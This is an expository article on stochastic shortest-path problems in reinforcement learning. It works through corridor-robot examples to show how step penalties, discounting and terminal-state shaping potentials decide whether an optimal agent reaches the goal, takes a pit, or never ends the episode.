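# Stochastic shortest-path problems in reinforcement learning and the incentive to end the episode

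## Episodes, terminal states and shortest-path problems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from the numerical rewards that follow them. Many of its tasks end, as when a game finishes, a robot reaches its charging dock, or a simulated car leaves the road. The stochastic shortest-path problem (SSP) is a standard mathematical model for such tasks. An agent moves through a set of states by choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. It incurs a cost for each move until it reaches a terminal state, where the costs stop. Solving the problem means finding the way of acting with the lowest expected total cost.

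In most textbook examples of shortest-path problems, the terminal state is the goal the designer wants the agent to reach. But a task can also end because the agent fails, gives up or is switched off, and the costs stop then too. An agent that minimises total cost may therefore do best by ending the task without completing it. Whether it does depends on how the designer sets the rewards and, in some cases, on how the learning algorithm values the end of an episode.

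### A robot in a corridor

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the field as a class of methods for sequential decision tasks, in which an agent interacts with an external environment. We can introduce the terms with a three-state example from White's *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016). The states can be pictured as three squares in a corridor with a door at the right-hand end. A robot starts in square 1 and moves left or right at each time step. Moving right from square 3 takes it through the door and ends the run. We assume that if it moves left from square 1, it hits a wall and stays there. Each step gives a reward of −1.

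The program that controls the robot is the agent. The square the robot occupies is the state, and left and right are the actions. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. Everything outside the agent is the environment. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto put the boundary at the limit of the agent's control, so a robot's motors are usually part of the environment. The computation of the reward is too. An agent may know exactly how the reward is computed, but it cannot change that rule and can only act to get more reward under it.

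One run from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of its rewards:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T,

where T is the last time step. Under the policy "always go right", the return is −3 from square 1, −2 from square 2 and −1 from square 3. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards.

The −1 is a step penalty, a fixed negative reward at every step until the episode ends, meant to make the robot hurry. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a designer who leaves it out. The designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, and finds that the robot never gets better at escaping, because a robot that wanders for an hour before it gets out has the same return, 1, as one that heads straight for the exit.

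A discount factor would also cure this. It is a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an escape on the third step is worth 0.81 and an escape on the thirtieth about 0.05. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. If a robot pushes against the left-hand wall of the corridor forever and receives −1 per step, its return is −∞ without discounting, but −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 with γ = 0.9.

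### Stopping, or earning zero for ever

A modeller can represent the end of an episode in two equivalent ways, either by stopping the sum of rewards at T or by letting time run on and sending the robot through the door into an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where every step earns zero reward. With the absorbing state, the rewards in the corridor are −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0 and so on, which still add up to −3. The two versions also give the same total under discounting. Sutton and Barto use the absorbing state because a single formula then covers tasks with and without an end. The terminal state has a value of zero in both versions.

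White shows how to do without the extra state. The robot that goes through the door reappears in square 1, ready for the next episode, and the discount factor on that single transition is 0, so nothing that happens later counts towards the return. If the zero is attached to square 1 itself instead of to the transition through the door, stepping back from square 2 into square 1 also cuts off all later penalties. That move then gets a value of −1, which White points out is wrong. Going on to the door from square 2 has a value of −2, so an agent that acted on these values would turn back instead of leaving.

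Control engineers usually write the same problems with costs in place of rewards. Bertsekas (2019), in *Exact Dynamic Programming*, gives a table for translating between the two, in which the reward of a stage is the negative of its cost and maximising value is the same as minimising cost. The robot's reward of −1 becomes a cost of 1, and its value of −3 becomes an expected cost of 3. The best policy does not change, because reversing every sign turns the largest value into the smallest cost. A survival bonus, which is a fixed positive reward at every step until the episode ends, becomes a negative cost at each of those steps.

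### The formal definition

An SSP is a type of Markov decision process, which means that the probabilities of the next state and cost depend only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. The modern analysis goes back to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (1991). Hansen (2012), in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, states the model compactly for finitely many states and actions. It consists of:

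- a set of states, one of which is the terminal state t;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities p(j | i, u), the probability that action u in state i leads to state j;
- costs g(i, u, j), the cost of that transition, which may be positive, zero or negative;
- the condition that t is absorbing and cost-free, so that p(t | t, u) = 1 and g(t, u, t) = 0 for every action u.

The expected cost of an action, g(i, u), is the average of g(i, u, j) over the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities.

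If every action has one certain outcome, the SSP reduces to finding the shortest route on a map, with road lengths as costs. The corridor becomes stochastic if its floor is slippery, so that each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and leaves the robot where it was with probability 0.2. No policy can then guarantee that the robot reaches the door within three steps, or within any fixed number of steps, but a policy can minimize the expected total cost.

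A policy is proper if it reaches the terminal state t with probability one from every starting state, and improper otherwise. Under Hansen's definition, which is easier to check, a policy is proper if, for some number m, it has a positive chance of reaching t within m steps from every state. If ρ is the smallest of these chances, the chance that the process is still running is at most 1 − ρ after m steps, at most (1 − ρ)² after 2m steps, and so on towards zero. On the slippery floor, "always go right" meets this definition with m = 3 and ρ = 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance that the robot is still in the corridor after 30 steps is below one in a thousand. "Always go left" is improper because it never reaches the door from any square.

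Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis assume that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite cost from at least one starting state. On an ordinary map, this means that every town has a route to the destination and every loop that misses the destination has positive length. If a loop had negative length, a traveller could keep lowering the total by going round it again. Under these assumptions, and a technical condition that always holds when there are finitely many actions, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis prove that an optimal policy exists and is proper.

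### The Bellman equation and the pursuit problem

Write J(i) for the lowest expected cost of getting from state i to the terminal state. Then J(t) = 0, and for every other state

J(i) = min over u of [ g(i, u) + Σ_j p(j | i, u) J(j) ].

This is the Bellman equation. In words, the lowest expected cost from a state equals the expected cost of the best next action plus the average lowest expected cost from the states that action may lead to. *The Reinforce Policy Gradient Algorithm Revisited* (Bhatnagar, 2023) uses the same equation for reinforcement learning and treats "episodic" and "stochastic shortest path" as two names for one setting.

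In the slippery corridor, moving right from square 3 costs 1 and leaves the robot in square 3 with probability 0.2, so J(3) = 1 + 0.2 J(3), which gives J(3) = 1.25. For square 2, J(2) = 1 + 0.2 J(2) + 0.8 × 1.25, which gives J(2) = 2.5. Similarly, J(1) = 3.75. Each square takes 1.25 attempts on average. Moving left from square 2 would give 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 4.5, which is worse than 2.5, so moving right is the better choice there.

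Eaton and Zadeh first posed the stochastic shortest-path problem in 1962 as a pursuit problem. A target moves at random among a finite number of places, and a pursuer has to intercept it in the least expected time. They treated the two positions as a single state, which makes capture a fixed destination even though the target keeps moving. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis credit them with the idea of a proper policy and with the main results for the case where every step before the destination has a positive expected cost.

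Eaton and Zadeh also gave a way to compute the solution, which Sladký (1968) sets out step by step in an early Czech study, *O Eatonově-Zadehově metodě*. The method starts with any guess at the cost from each state. It puts these guesses into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the minimum for each state, and uses the results as new guesses, repeating until they stop changing. In the corridor without the slippery floor, guesses of 0 for all three squares become 1, 1, 1 in the first round, then 2, 2, 1, and then 3, 2, 1, which is correct. The correct values spread backwards from the door by one square per round. Many learning algorithms use the same principle, called bootstrapping. They estimate the value of a state from the estimated value of the next state, so an error in the value of the final state also spreads backwards.

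Other authors called the problem the "first passage problem" or "transient programming". Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, who introduced the present name, said they felt "only slightly guilty" about adding a fourth name. Their mathematical contribution was to allow both positive and negative costs in the same problem. A negative cost is a reward for taking a step, so an agent in their model can have reasons to keep going as well as to stop.

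### Discounting as a random ending

Every discounted problem is equivalent to an SSP, even if it has no terminal state. The construction Hansen describes adds a terminal state t. At every step, whatever the state and action, the process moves to t with probability 1 − γ and continues as before with probability γ, so each original transition probability is multiplied by γ. The expected cost of each action stays the same, and the discount factor is dropped.

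To see that the two problems agree, consider the cost of the step that comes after the first k. The agent pays it only if the process has survived k chances of ending, and the probability of that is γᵏ. The expected contribution of the step is therefore γᵏ times its original cost, which is exactly its weight in the discounted sum. Both problems have the Bellman equation

J(i) = min over u of [ g(i, u) + γ Σ_j p(j | i, u) J(j) ],

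and one can read the γ either as a lower weight on the future or as the chance that there will be a future. The expected number of steps before the end is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. Every policy in the new problem is proper, including "always go left", because the process ends by chance whatever the robot does.

Discounting an existing SSP, however, can change its solution. Hansen warns that a policy which cycles for ever has a finite cost under discounting, and that this cost may be lower than that of the best policy which is sure to reach the goal. Suppose that the corridor door sticks, and that forcing it costs 20 instead of 1. Without discounting, a robot in square 3 should force the door, since moving about inside the corridor costs 1 per step without limit. With γ = 0.9, staying inside for ever costs only 10, and the best policy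 never opens the door. This is because the random ending stops the process after ten steps on average, so waiting for it has a lower expected cost than forcing the door.

### Terminal states and goals

Nobody would call that chance ending a goal, but it meets the definition of a terminal state, which requires only that the process never leaves the state and incurs no further costs there. Hansen and Bhatnagar both write "goal or terminal state" as if the terms were interchangeable, which is harmless when success is the only way an episode can end.

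Practical reinforcement learning has many other exits. According to Gymnasium's *Env*, part of the documentation of a standard software toolkit, a terminal state "can be positive or negative", with reaching the goal and moving into lava as the examples. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* lists task success, task failure and a robot falling down together as forms of termination, and distinguishes them all from truncation, in which something outside the task, such as a time limit, cuts the episode off. Sutton and Barto remark that a won game and a lost game can end in the same terminal state, with different rewards for the two outcomes. The difference between winning and losing then lies entirely in those rewards. In their example of a cart that must keep a pole upright, the one terminal state is failure: the cart earns +1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart runs off the track.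 The designer hopes the agent will never get there. (The example is an episodic task but falls outside the assumptions of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, since balancing for ever has a cost of minus infinity.)

If an open stairwell replaces the wall at the left-hand end of the corridor, the episode also ends when the robot falls in. The floor is dry again and every step costs 1. From square 1, reaching the door costs 3 and falling into the stairwell costs 1, so the step into the stairwell attains the minimum in the Bellman equation. The designer may have labelled the door "goal" and the stairwell "accident", but these labels are the designer's interpretation and don't appear in the equation, which contains the costs and the points at which they stop.

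## When ending early is the optimal policy

The robot next to the stairwell falls in because that is its lowest-cost way to end the episode. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis worked out conditions under which an agent that minimises total cost is sure to end the episode. Their theorem does not determine which exit the agent takes, which depends on how the cost of walking to each exit compares with the reward there.

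### Conditions for ending the episode

The theorem guarantees an optimal proper policy if at least one policy is proper and every improper policy has infinite cost from some starting state. It also requires that the actions available in each state form a compact set (a range of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its endpoints) and that the costs and transition probabilities vary smoothly enough with the action.

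Under these assumptions, the Bellman equation has exactly one solution with J(t) = 0, and that solution gives the lowest expected costs. Value iteration converges to it from any starting guess. A policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal if and only if its actions attain the minimum in the Bellman equation.

The reason is short enough to give here. Suppose that J solves the Bellman equation with a finite value for every state, and let μ be a policy whose actions attain the minimum. Applying the equation t times in a row gives

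J(i) = (expected cost of the first t steps under μ) + (expected value of J at the state reached after t steps).

The last term stays bounded because there are finitely many states. If μ were improper, the first term would grow without limit from some starting state, and J would have to be infinite there. So μ must end the episode with probability one, and J is the cost of following μ. If there were two solutions, each would be the cost of some proper policy, and the same argument shows that neither could be larger than the other.

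The theorem fails without the compactness condition. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) illustrates this with the "blackmailer's problem". At each step the agent demands an amount u, greater than 0 and at most 1. It receives u, and the episode ends with probability u², so larger demands are more likely to end the payments. An agent that always demands the same u on average lasts 1/u² steps and collects 1/u in total, which is 10 for u = 0.1 and 100 for u = 0.01. Each of these policies is proper, but none is optimal because a smaller demand always collects more on average. Adding u = 0 would make the set of actions compact, but the agent could then demand nothing forever at zero cost, which violates the theorem's requirement that improper policies have infinite cost.

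### Loops that cost nothing

The infinite cost of improper policies makes ending the episode attractive, and Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis use a small example to show how much depends on it. The example has two states, A and B, besides the terminal state. From A, the agent can end the episode at a cost of −1 (a reward of 1) or move to B at zero cost. From B, it can only move back to A, also at zero cost. The best policy is to end the episode from A, so the lowest cost from both states is −1. The improper policy of moving between A and B forever costs 0, which is worse than −1 but not infinite.

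The Bellman equation for this problem is

J(A) = min{−1, J(B)}, J(B) = J(A).

The correct values satisfy it, but so does any other pair of equal numbers below −1. Suppose value iteration starts at −5 for both states. The update for A takes the smaller of −1 and −5, and the update for B copies the value of A, so both stay at −5 forever. An agent acting on these values would keep circling, because leaving has a cost of −1 and moving to the other state seems to lead to a cost of −5, although no exit has that cost. If every move between A and B cost 0.1, the false values would rise by 0.1 per round, and after about forty rounds leaving would have the lower estimated cost.

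A similar difficulty arises in optimal stopping problems, where the agent incurs no cost until it stops and the cost of stopping depends on the state. The agent has to stop at some point, but the costs give it no reason to. If stopping costs 3 in one state and 5 in another, an agent that never stops has a total cost of 0, which is lower than the cost of stopping in either state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis remark that the modeller must therefore make the stopping costs negative, subtracting a constant from all of them if necessary, "providing an incentive to stop". Even then, their theorem does not cover the problem, because never stopping still has a cost of zero instead of infinity.

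Bertsekas and Yu later proved that, for many problems of this type, the best result from policies that are sure to stop is as good as the best result from any policy, as long as no policy can push the total cost down to minus infinity. Under the same condition, value iteration finds the optimal costs if the starting guess is nowhere below them. One of their examples is a search of several sites for a valuable object, where each search has a positive or zero cost and stopping is free or brings a gain.

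### A small cost on every step

For loops in general, Bertsekas and Yu use what they call the δ-perturbed problem. They add a small positive number δ to the cost of every step outside the terminal state and leave the terminal state free. Bertsekas (2017), in *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, extends the method to infinitely many states and writes the effect on a policy π as

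(new cost of π from state i) = (old cost of π from i) + δ × (expected number of steps before the end).

If the expected number of steps is infinite, the new cost is infinite too, however small δ is; otherwise, the new cost approaches the old one as δ shrinks. Bertsekas and Yu prove that, with finitely many states and finite optimal costs, every optimal policy of the perturbed problem is proper. As δ goes to zero, the optimal costs of the perturbed problem approach the lowest costs that proper policies can achieve in the original problem.

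This δ is a step penalty. Mathematicians add it to exclude policies that never end, and designers use the same formula to make the agent hurry. Francis-Staite (2022), in *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments*, recommends adding a small ε only to actions with zero cost. She also doubts that zero-cost loops are realistic, since most actions take the user some time.

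In the theory, δ goes to zero, so the ranking of the proper policies by their original costs is preserved. In practice, a designer uses a fixed value such as 1 or 0.01, and the term δ × (number of steps) then favours short episodes over long ones, however they end.

The other difference arises when the agent should stay where it is. The smallest example in Bertsekas and Yu has a single state, where the agent can stay at a cost of a or leave at a cost of b. Suppose a robot is in a closed room whose only exit is a pit, and falling in costs 5. If staying is free (a = 0), the robot's best policy is to stay for ever, at a total cost of 0. If staying costs a millionth per step, staying for ever costs infinitely much, so the best policy is to jump at once. The perturbed problem gives the lowest cost among policies that end, which here is 5, even though the original problem has a better policy that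 never ends. If a is negative, staying earns a survival bonus, and the robot should stay whatever the value of b.

Guillot and Stauffer (2017), in *The Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, avoid the perturbation by defining the problem as finding the lowest-cost policy among those that are certain to end. They then need only two assumptions, that every state has a path to the terminal state and that no cycle has a negative total cost. This also allows zero-cost cycles, which are common on ordinary maps. An agent that solves this version of the problem will also jump into the pit, because jumping is the only policy that ends the episode.

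### Several exits in one terminal state

The theorem assumes a single terminal state t, but the corridor has two exits, a door and a stairwell. A modeller can merge them by sending every final transition to t and adding the exit's reward to that of the last step. If an action may lead to either exit, the model uses the expected reward. Suppose a step has a reward of −1 and leads to an exit worth +10 with probability 0.7 or one worth −5 with probability 0.3. In the merged model, this step leads to t with certainty and has an expected reward of −1 + 7 − 1.5 = 4.5. Merging the exits does not affect the choice of action, because rewards enter the Bellman equation only as expected values.

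A policy is proper in the merged model if it is sure to reach t through some exit. The theorem therefore guarantees that an optimal agent ends the episode, but not that it does so through the exit the designer intended.

Adding a pit can make the assumptions easier to satisfy. Guillot and Stauffer show that a proper policy exists whenever every state has a path to the terminal state, because an agent acting at random will then eventually reach it. If a corridor's only exit is bricked up, no policy is proper and the theorem does not apply. Adding a pit at the other end restores a proper policy. With a cost of 1 per step, all three assumptions then hold, and the optimal policy is to walk into the pit.

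### Comparing two exits

When every step has the same reward r, the return from reaching an exit after n steps is

return = n × r + exit payoff.

A robot in a corridor starts 2 steps from a pit on its left and 20 steps from the goal on its right. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −5 for falling into the pit, and r = −1 for each step. Going to the goal gives a return of −20 + 10 = −10, and going to the pit gives −2 − 5 = −7. The pit is the better choice, even though the designer set its reward 15 points below the goal's, because the robot loses 18 more points walking to the goal.

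In general, with a step penalty of c, the pit wins when

pit payoff > goal payoff − c × (steps to the goal − steps to the pit).

Here the right-hand side is 10 − 18 = −8. At a pit payoff of −8, both exits give −10. At −9, the pit gives −11, so the goal is better. The pit therefore needs a penalty of more than 8. The right size depends on the length of the corridor as well as on how bad the designer considers a fall. If the goal were 40 steps away, the penalty would have to exceed 28.

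Whether the pit is the better choice also depends on where the robot starts. Let k be the number of steps to the pit, so that the goal is 22 − k steps away. With a pit payoff of −5, reaching the goal returns k − 12 and entering the pit returns −5 − k. The pit is better for k = 1, 2 or 3, and the goal is better from k = 4 onwards. A designer who tested the trained robot only from the middle of the corridor would never see it choose the pit. An agent that acts partly at random while learning will sometimes stray into the three squares nearest the pit, where the best policy is to enter it.

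Even when the goal is the better exit, an algorithm may take time to reach a policy that goes there. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis show that policy iteration, another standard method, works under their assumptions. It starts from any proper policy and computes the value of each state under that policy. It then switches each state to the action that is best given those values, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Suppose the pit gives a reward of −9, so that the goal is still the better exit, and the method starts from "always go left". In the first round, only the square next to the goal switches to "right", because a step right from any other square leads to one where the current policy goes back to the pit. The change spreads by one square per round and reaches the robot's starting square in the twentieth. Until then, the current policy takes the robot into the pit.

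The comparison shifts again if the floor is slippery. Suppose that each move succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot in place at the usual cost of 1. Each square then takes 1/p attempts on average, so the expected returns with a pit payoff of −9 are

- goal: 10 − 20/p
- pit: −9 − 2/p

Heading for the pit is optimal when 18/p > 19, that is, when p is below 18/19 (about 0.947). On a dry floor, the expected return is −10 for the goal and −11 for the pit. With p = 0.9, it is −12.2 for the goal and −11.2 for the pit, and with p = 0.5, it is −30 for the goal and −13 for the pit. The reward function is the same in all three cases. Slipping, which never puts the robot in the pit, makes the pit the better choice only because it adds more steps to the long walk to the goal than to the short walk to the pit.

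The two exits tie when the pit payoff is 10 − 18/p, which falls to −12.5 at p = 0.8 and to −26 at p = 0.5. A designer who wants the robot to go for the goal on all of these floors has to make the penalty large enough for the floor with the lowest p. The penalty also has to allow for anything else that makes the goal slower to reach than expected, such as a weak motor or a detour.

### Adding a constant to every reward

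Adding a constant k to the reward for every step raises the return of an episode by k times its length. This can change which policy is optimal in the corridor, where episodes differ in length, but it would not if all episodes had the same length. The following table uses the dry corridor with the original pit payoff of −5 and varies only the step reward.

| Step reward | Pit, 2 steps | Goal, 20 steps | Never ending | Best choice |
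|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −7 | −10 | −∞ | pit |
| −0.5 | −6 | 0 | −∞ | goal |
| 0 | −5 | 10 | 0 | goal, at any speed |
| +0.5 | −4 | 20 | +∞ | never ending |

The robot goes to the goal without delay only if the step reward is between −15/18 (about −0.83) and 0. Below that range, it enters the pit. Above it, every extra step adds to the total, so the robot avoids any exit and can stand next to the goal forever without entering. A larger penalty for the pit extends the lower end of the range. With a pit payoff of −50, the step reward can go down to about −3.3. Changing the pit does not raise the upper limit.

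A worked exercise in Stanford's reinforcement learning course *CS234* (2022) shows that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. This scales every return by the same factor. Adding a constant k to every reward also preserves the ranking in a discounted task that never ends, since it raises the value of every state under every policy by k/(1 − γ). With k = 1 and γ = 0.9, each value rises by 10.

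The difference arises because a terminal state has a reward of zero by definition. A negative step reward therefore makes being in the episode worse than being out of it, and a positive one makes it better. If the robot kept receiving k per step after the end, the ranking would again stay the same under discounting. Subtracting the average reward from all rewards, a common way to help learning in continuing tasks, can thus change what an agent should do in an episodic task. Potential-based shaping adds rewards without this problem if the designer handles the end of the episode correctly.

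### What discounting changes

As with the sticking door, if each step costs 1, discounting limits the total cost of wandering for ever to 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, a robot at the edge of the pit can step in, which costs 1 plus the penalty, or wander for ever, which costs 10, so wandering is better if the penalty is more than 9. The distance to the pit doesn't matter, because the steps up to the edge cost the same in both cases. With γ = 0.99, the penalty has to exceed 99. Without discounting, no finite penalty would be enough, and a robot whose door is bricked up would choose a pit with a payoff of −1,000 over wandering for ever.

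In the corridor with a working door, wandering is never the best choice, because the robot can always reach the goal and the goal has a positive reward. Wandering can become the best choice when the way to the goal is risky. If the robot must cross a narrow ledge, for example, one step might take it to the goal (+10) with probability 0.9 and to the pit with probability 0.1. With a pit penalty of 20, crossing has an expected return of −1 + 9 − 2 = 6. The designer then raises the penalty to 200 to make the robot more careful. Crossing now has an expected return of −1 + 9 − 20 = −12, while wandering forever has a return of −10 with γ = 0.9, so the robot never crosses. The higher penalty may make the robot take a safer route if there is one, but otherwise it stops the robot from finishing. Planning researchers face a similar choice when they set penalties for dead ends.

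Discounting also affects the comparison between exits. It shrinks the total step penalty of a long walk, which favors the distant goal, but it also shrinks the goal's reward. With γ = 0.9, the step penalties on the way to the goal total 8.8 instead of 20, and the reward of +10 is worth only 1.35 at the start, for a return of −7.4. The pit, with a reward of −5, gives a return of −6.4 and is still better. The two exits now tie at a pit reward of about −6.1 instead of −8, so the pit is better over a smaller range of rewards. For large rewards, discounting has the opposite effect. If the goal has a reward of +100 and a "give up" exit with a reward of +8 replaces the pit, the undiscounted returns are 80 for the goal and 6 for giving up. With γ = 0.9 they are 4.7 and 5.3, so the robot gives up.

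Teachers use this dependence as an exercise. Swarthmore College's *Lab 5* describes a small grid with a close exit paying +1, a distant exit paying +10 and a row of cliff squares along the bottom, each of which ends the episode with −10. In Swarthmore College's *Project 3*, students keep the grid and its payoffs fixed and look for values of the discount factor, the noise in the agent's movements and the "living reward" (the step reward) that produce each of five behaviours: taking the close exit along the cliff, the close exit by the safer route, the distant exit along the cliff, or the distant exit by the safer route, and avoiding both exits and the cliff for ever. With no noise, γ = 0.9 and a living reward of 2, the agent does the last of these, because staying in the grid for ever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, more than either exit pays.

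Many designers care about total reward but train with a discount factor because it makes learning more stable. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) construct an example in which discounting produces the worst possible policy, in *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap Between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward*. The example has two states and a terminal state. In the first state, the agent can stay or move to the second, with a reward of −1 either way. In the second, it can finish with a reward of −1 or return to the first with a reward of γ, the discount factor.

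An agent in the second state that keeps going round receives γ, then −1, then γ, then −1, and so on. Each −1 arrives one step after a γ, so discounting multiplies it by one more factor of γ, and the two cancel. The loop therefore has a discounted value of 0, while finishing has a value of −1, so the best discounted policy never finishes. But the agent's total undiscounted reward drops by 1 − γ every round and falls to minus infinity. Going straight to the end from the first state would have given it a total of −2.

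Yin and colleagues stress that this happens for every γ below 1. This is correct, but it relies on a reward that changes with γ. If the reward for going back is fixed at 0.9, the loop is better with γ = 0.9, but with γ = 0.99 its value from the second state is about −4.5, so finishing at −1 is better. Raising γ far enough therefore solves the problem for any one fixed reward function of this kind, but the example shows that no single discount factor is safe for all of them.

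To fix this, they propose changing the value of the terminal state from zero to 2/γ. Finishing from the second state is then worth −1 + γ × 2/γ = 1, compared with 0 for the loop, so the same policy is best under both discounted and total reward. This amounts to a bonus of 2 for ending the episode, and it works here because there is only one way to end it. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9 and a pit payoff of −9, the goal is worth −7.4 and the pit −10. A bonus of 10 on both exits adds 9 to the pit but only 1.4 to the goal, because the goal is 20 steps away. The pit is then worth −1 and the goal −6.1, which makes the pit the better choice, so the bonus has to go to the goal alone.

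## Shaping bonuses paid at the end of an episode

A robot that gets a reward only at the goal may wander for a long time before it first gets there. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, usually for progress, to speed up learning. The designer still cares only about the original task, but the extra rewards also count towards the return, so they can change which policy is best and which exit it leads to.

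Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows the same problem in a short row of states where each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat them forever.

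### Bonuses that cancel

Klassen's slides present the solution that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the row of states, with no discounting and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, shaping adds 3 to the reward for a forward move and subtracts 3 from the reward for a backward move. So going forward and back still gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

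The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the discounted sum of the bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials between the first and the last cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot affect the choice of policy. If the task never ends and the potentials are bounded, the discounted last potential shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

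Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, in this setting, a policy is optimal with the bonuses exactly when it is optimal without them. The proof in Klassen's slides subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the original task's Bellman equation, which gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task. The value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions is unchanged.

A poor potential therefore doesn't change the optimal policy, but it may slow learning. A good one approximates the value of each state. Ng, Harada and Russell ran a test on a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. In the slippery corridor with three squares, this formula gives the exact values, −3.75, −2.5 and −1.25.

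### The potential left over at an exit

When an episode ends after N steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in the return. It depends on which exit the agent took and how long it took to get there. Suppose the goal in the long corridor has a potential of 100 and lies 20 steps away, and the pit has a potential of 60 and lies 2 steps away. With γ = 0.9, the leftover terms are

- goal: 0.9²⁰ × 100 ≈ 12.2
- pit: 0.9² × 60 = 48.6

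Shaping thus shifts the comparison towards the pit by about 36 points, although the designer gave the goal the higher potential. With a pit payoff of −9, the goal was worth 2.6 more than the pit before shaping, and the pit is now worth about 34 more than the goal. To make the goal the better exit again, the designer would have to raise the penalty for the pit from 9 to about 47.

Most of this comes from the difference in distance. If both exits had a potential of 100, the leftover would be 81 for the pit and still 12.2 for the goal. Negative potentials instead favour the more distant exit, because a negative leftover shrinks with time.

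### The zero-potential rule

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with a single decision. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent can move to a terminal state with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or to another with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second move is better in the original task. With shaping, the first move earns 1,000γ and the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the worse move whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

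In his earlier doctoral thesis, Grześ proposed giving no shaping bonus on the final step. He now points out that this only moves the problem back by one state. The sum of the bonuses still contains γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁), so the agent prefers exits whose neighbouring states have high potentials. He instead keeps the bonus on the final step and sets the potential of the terminal state to zero. The final bonus is then −Φ(s_N₋₁), and the bonuses of every episode add up to −Φ(s₀), whichever exit the agent takes.

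The counterexample is consistent with the 1999 theorem. In the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) notes that the theorem concerns discounted tasks that never end, and that the requirement of zero potential at terminal states was added later for episodic tasks. If the agent instead stays in an absorbing state forever and the bonuses continue, each further step gives a bonus of γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ. The discounted sum of these bonuses is −Φ, which cancels the leftover exactly. A program that stops the episode at the exit never adds these bonuses, so the leftover stays in the return. Setting the terminal potential to zero applies the whole correction on the last step.

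Grześ also analyses undiscounted stochastic shortest-path problems, using a linear program (an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are linear). Its variables are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. Apart from the starting state, the agent enters every ordinary state as often as it leaves it, so the potentials of these states cancel. It enters an exit without ever leaving, so apart from the constant −Φ(s₀), shaping adds

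Σ_g Φ(g) × (probability that the episode ends at g).

This sum is the same for every proper policy only if all exits have equal potentials. Any common value works in an undiscounted task, but with discounting, a nonzero value still favours some exits over others, as the leftovers of 81 and 12.2 show.

The rule also matters when there are several agents. Grześ describes a game in which two agents can either collect a safe reward of 9 or enter a second round, which pays 10 if their actions match and −10 if they differ. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone, so no pair of strategies that ends in the −10 state is an equilibrium, because the first agent could do better by choosing the safe reward. But if the game stops after two steps and the −10 state has a large enough potential, a pair of strategies that ends there becomes a new equilibrium.

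Some episodes end at a fixed time instead of in a particular state. Grześ treats the state the agent is in at that time as terminal for that episode and sets its potential to zero. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes where the agent only passes through it.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, instead keep the ordinary potential in the last state when time runs out after 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the leftover is at most about 4% of the largest potential. The correct treatment depends on what the algorithm does at the time limit. If the return stops there, Grześ's rule is needed. If the algorithm treats the limit as truncation and adds the estimated value of the last state, that value is already lower by Φ(s_N) in the shaped task, which cancels the leftover. Also setting the potential to zero in this case would leave an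 error of −γᴺΦ(s_N).

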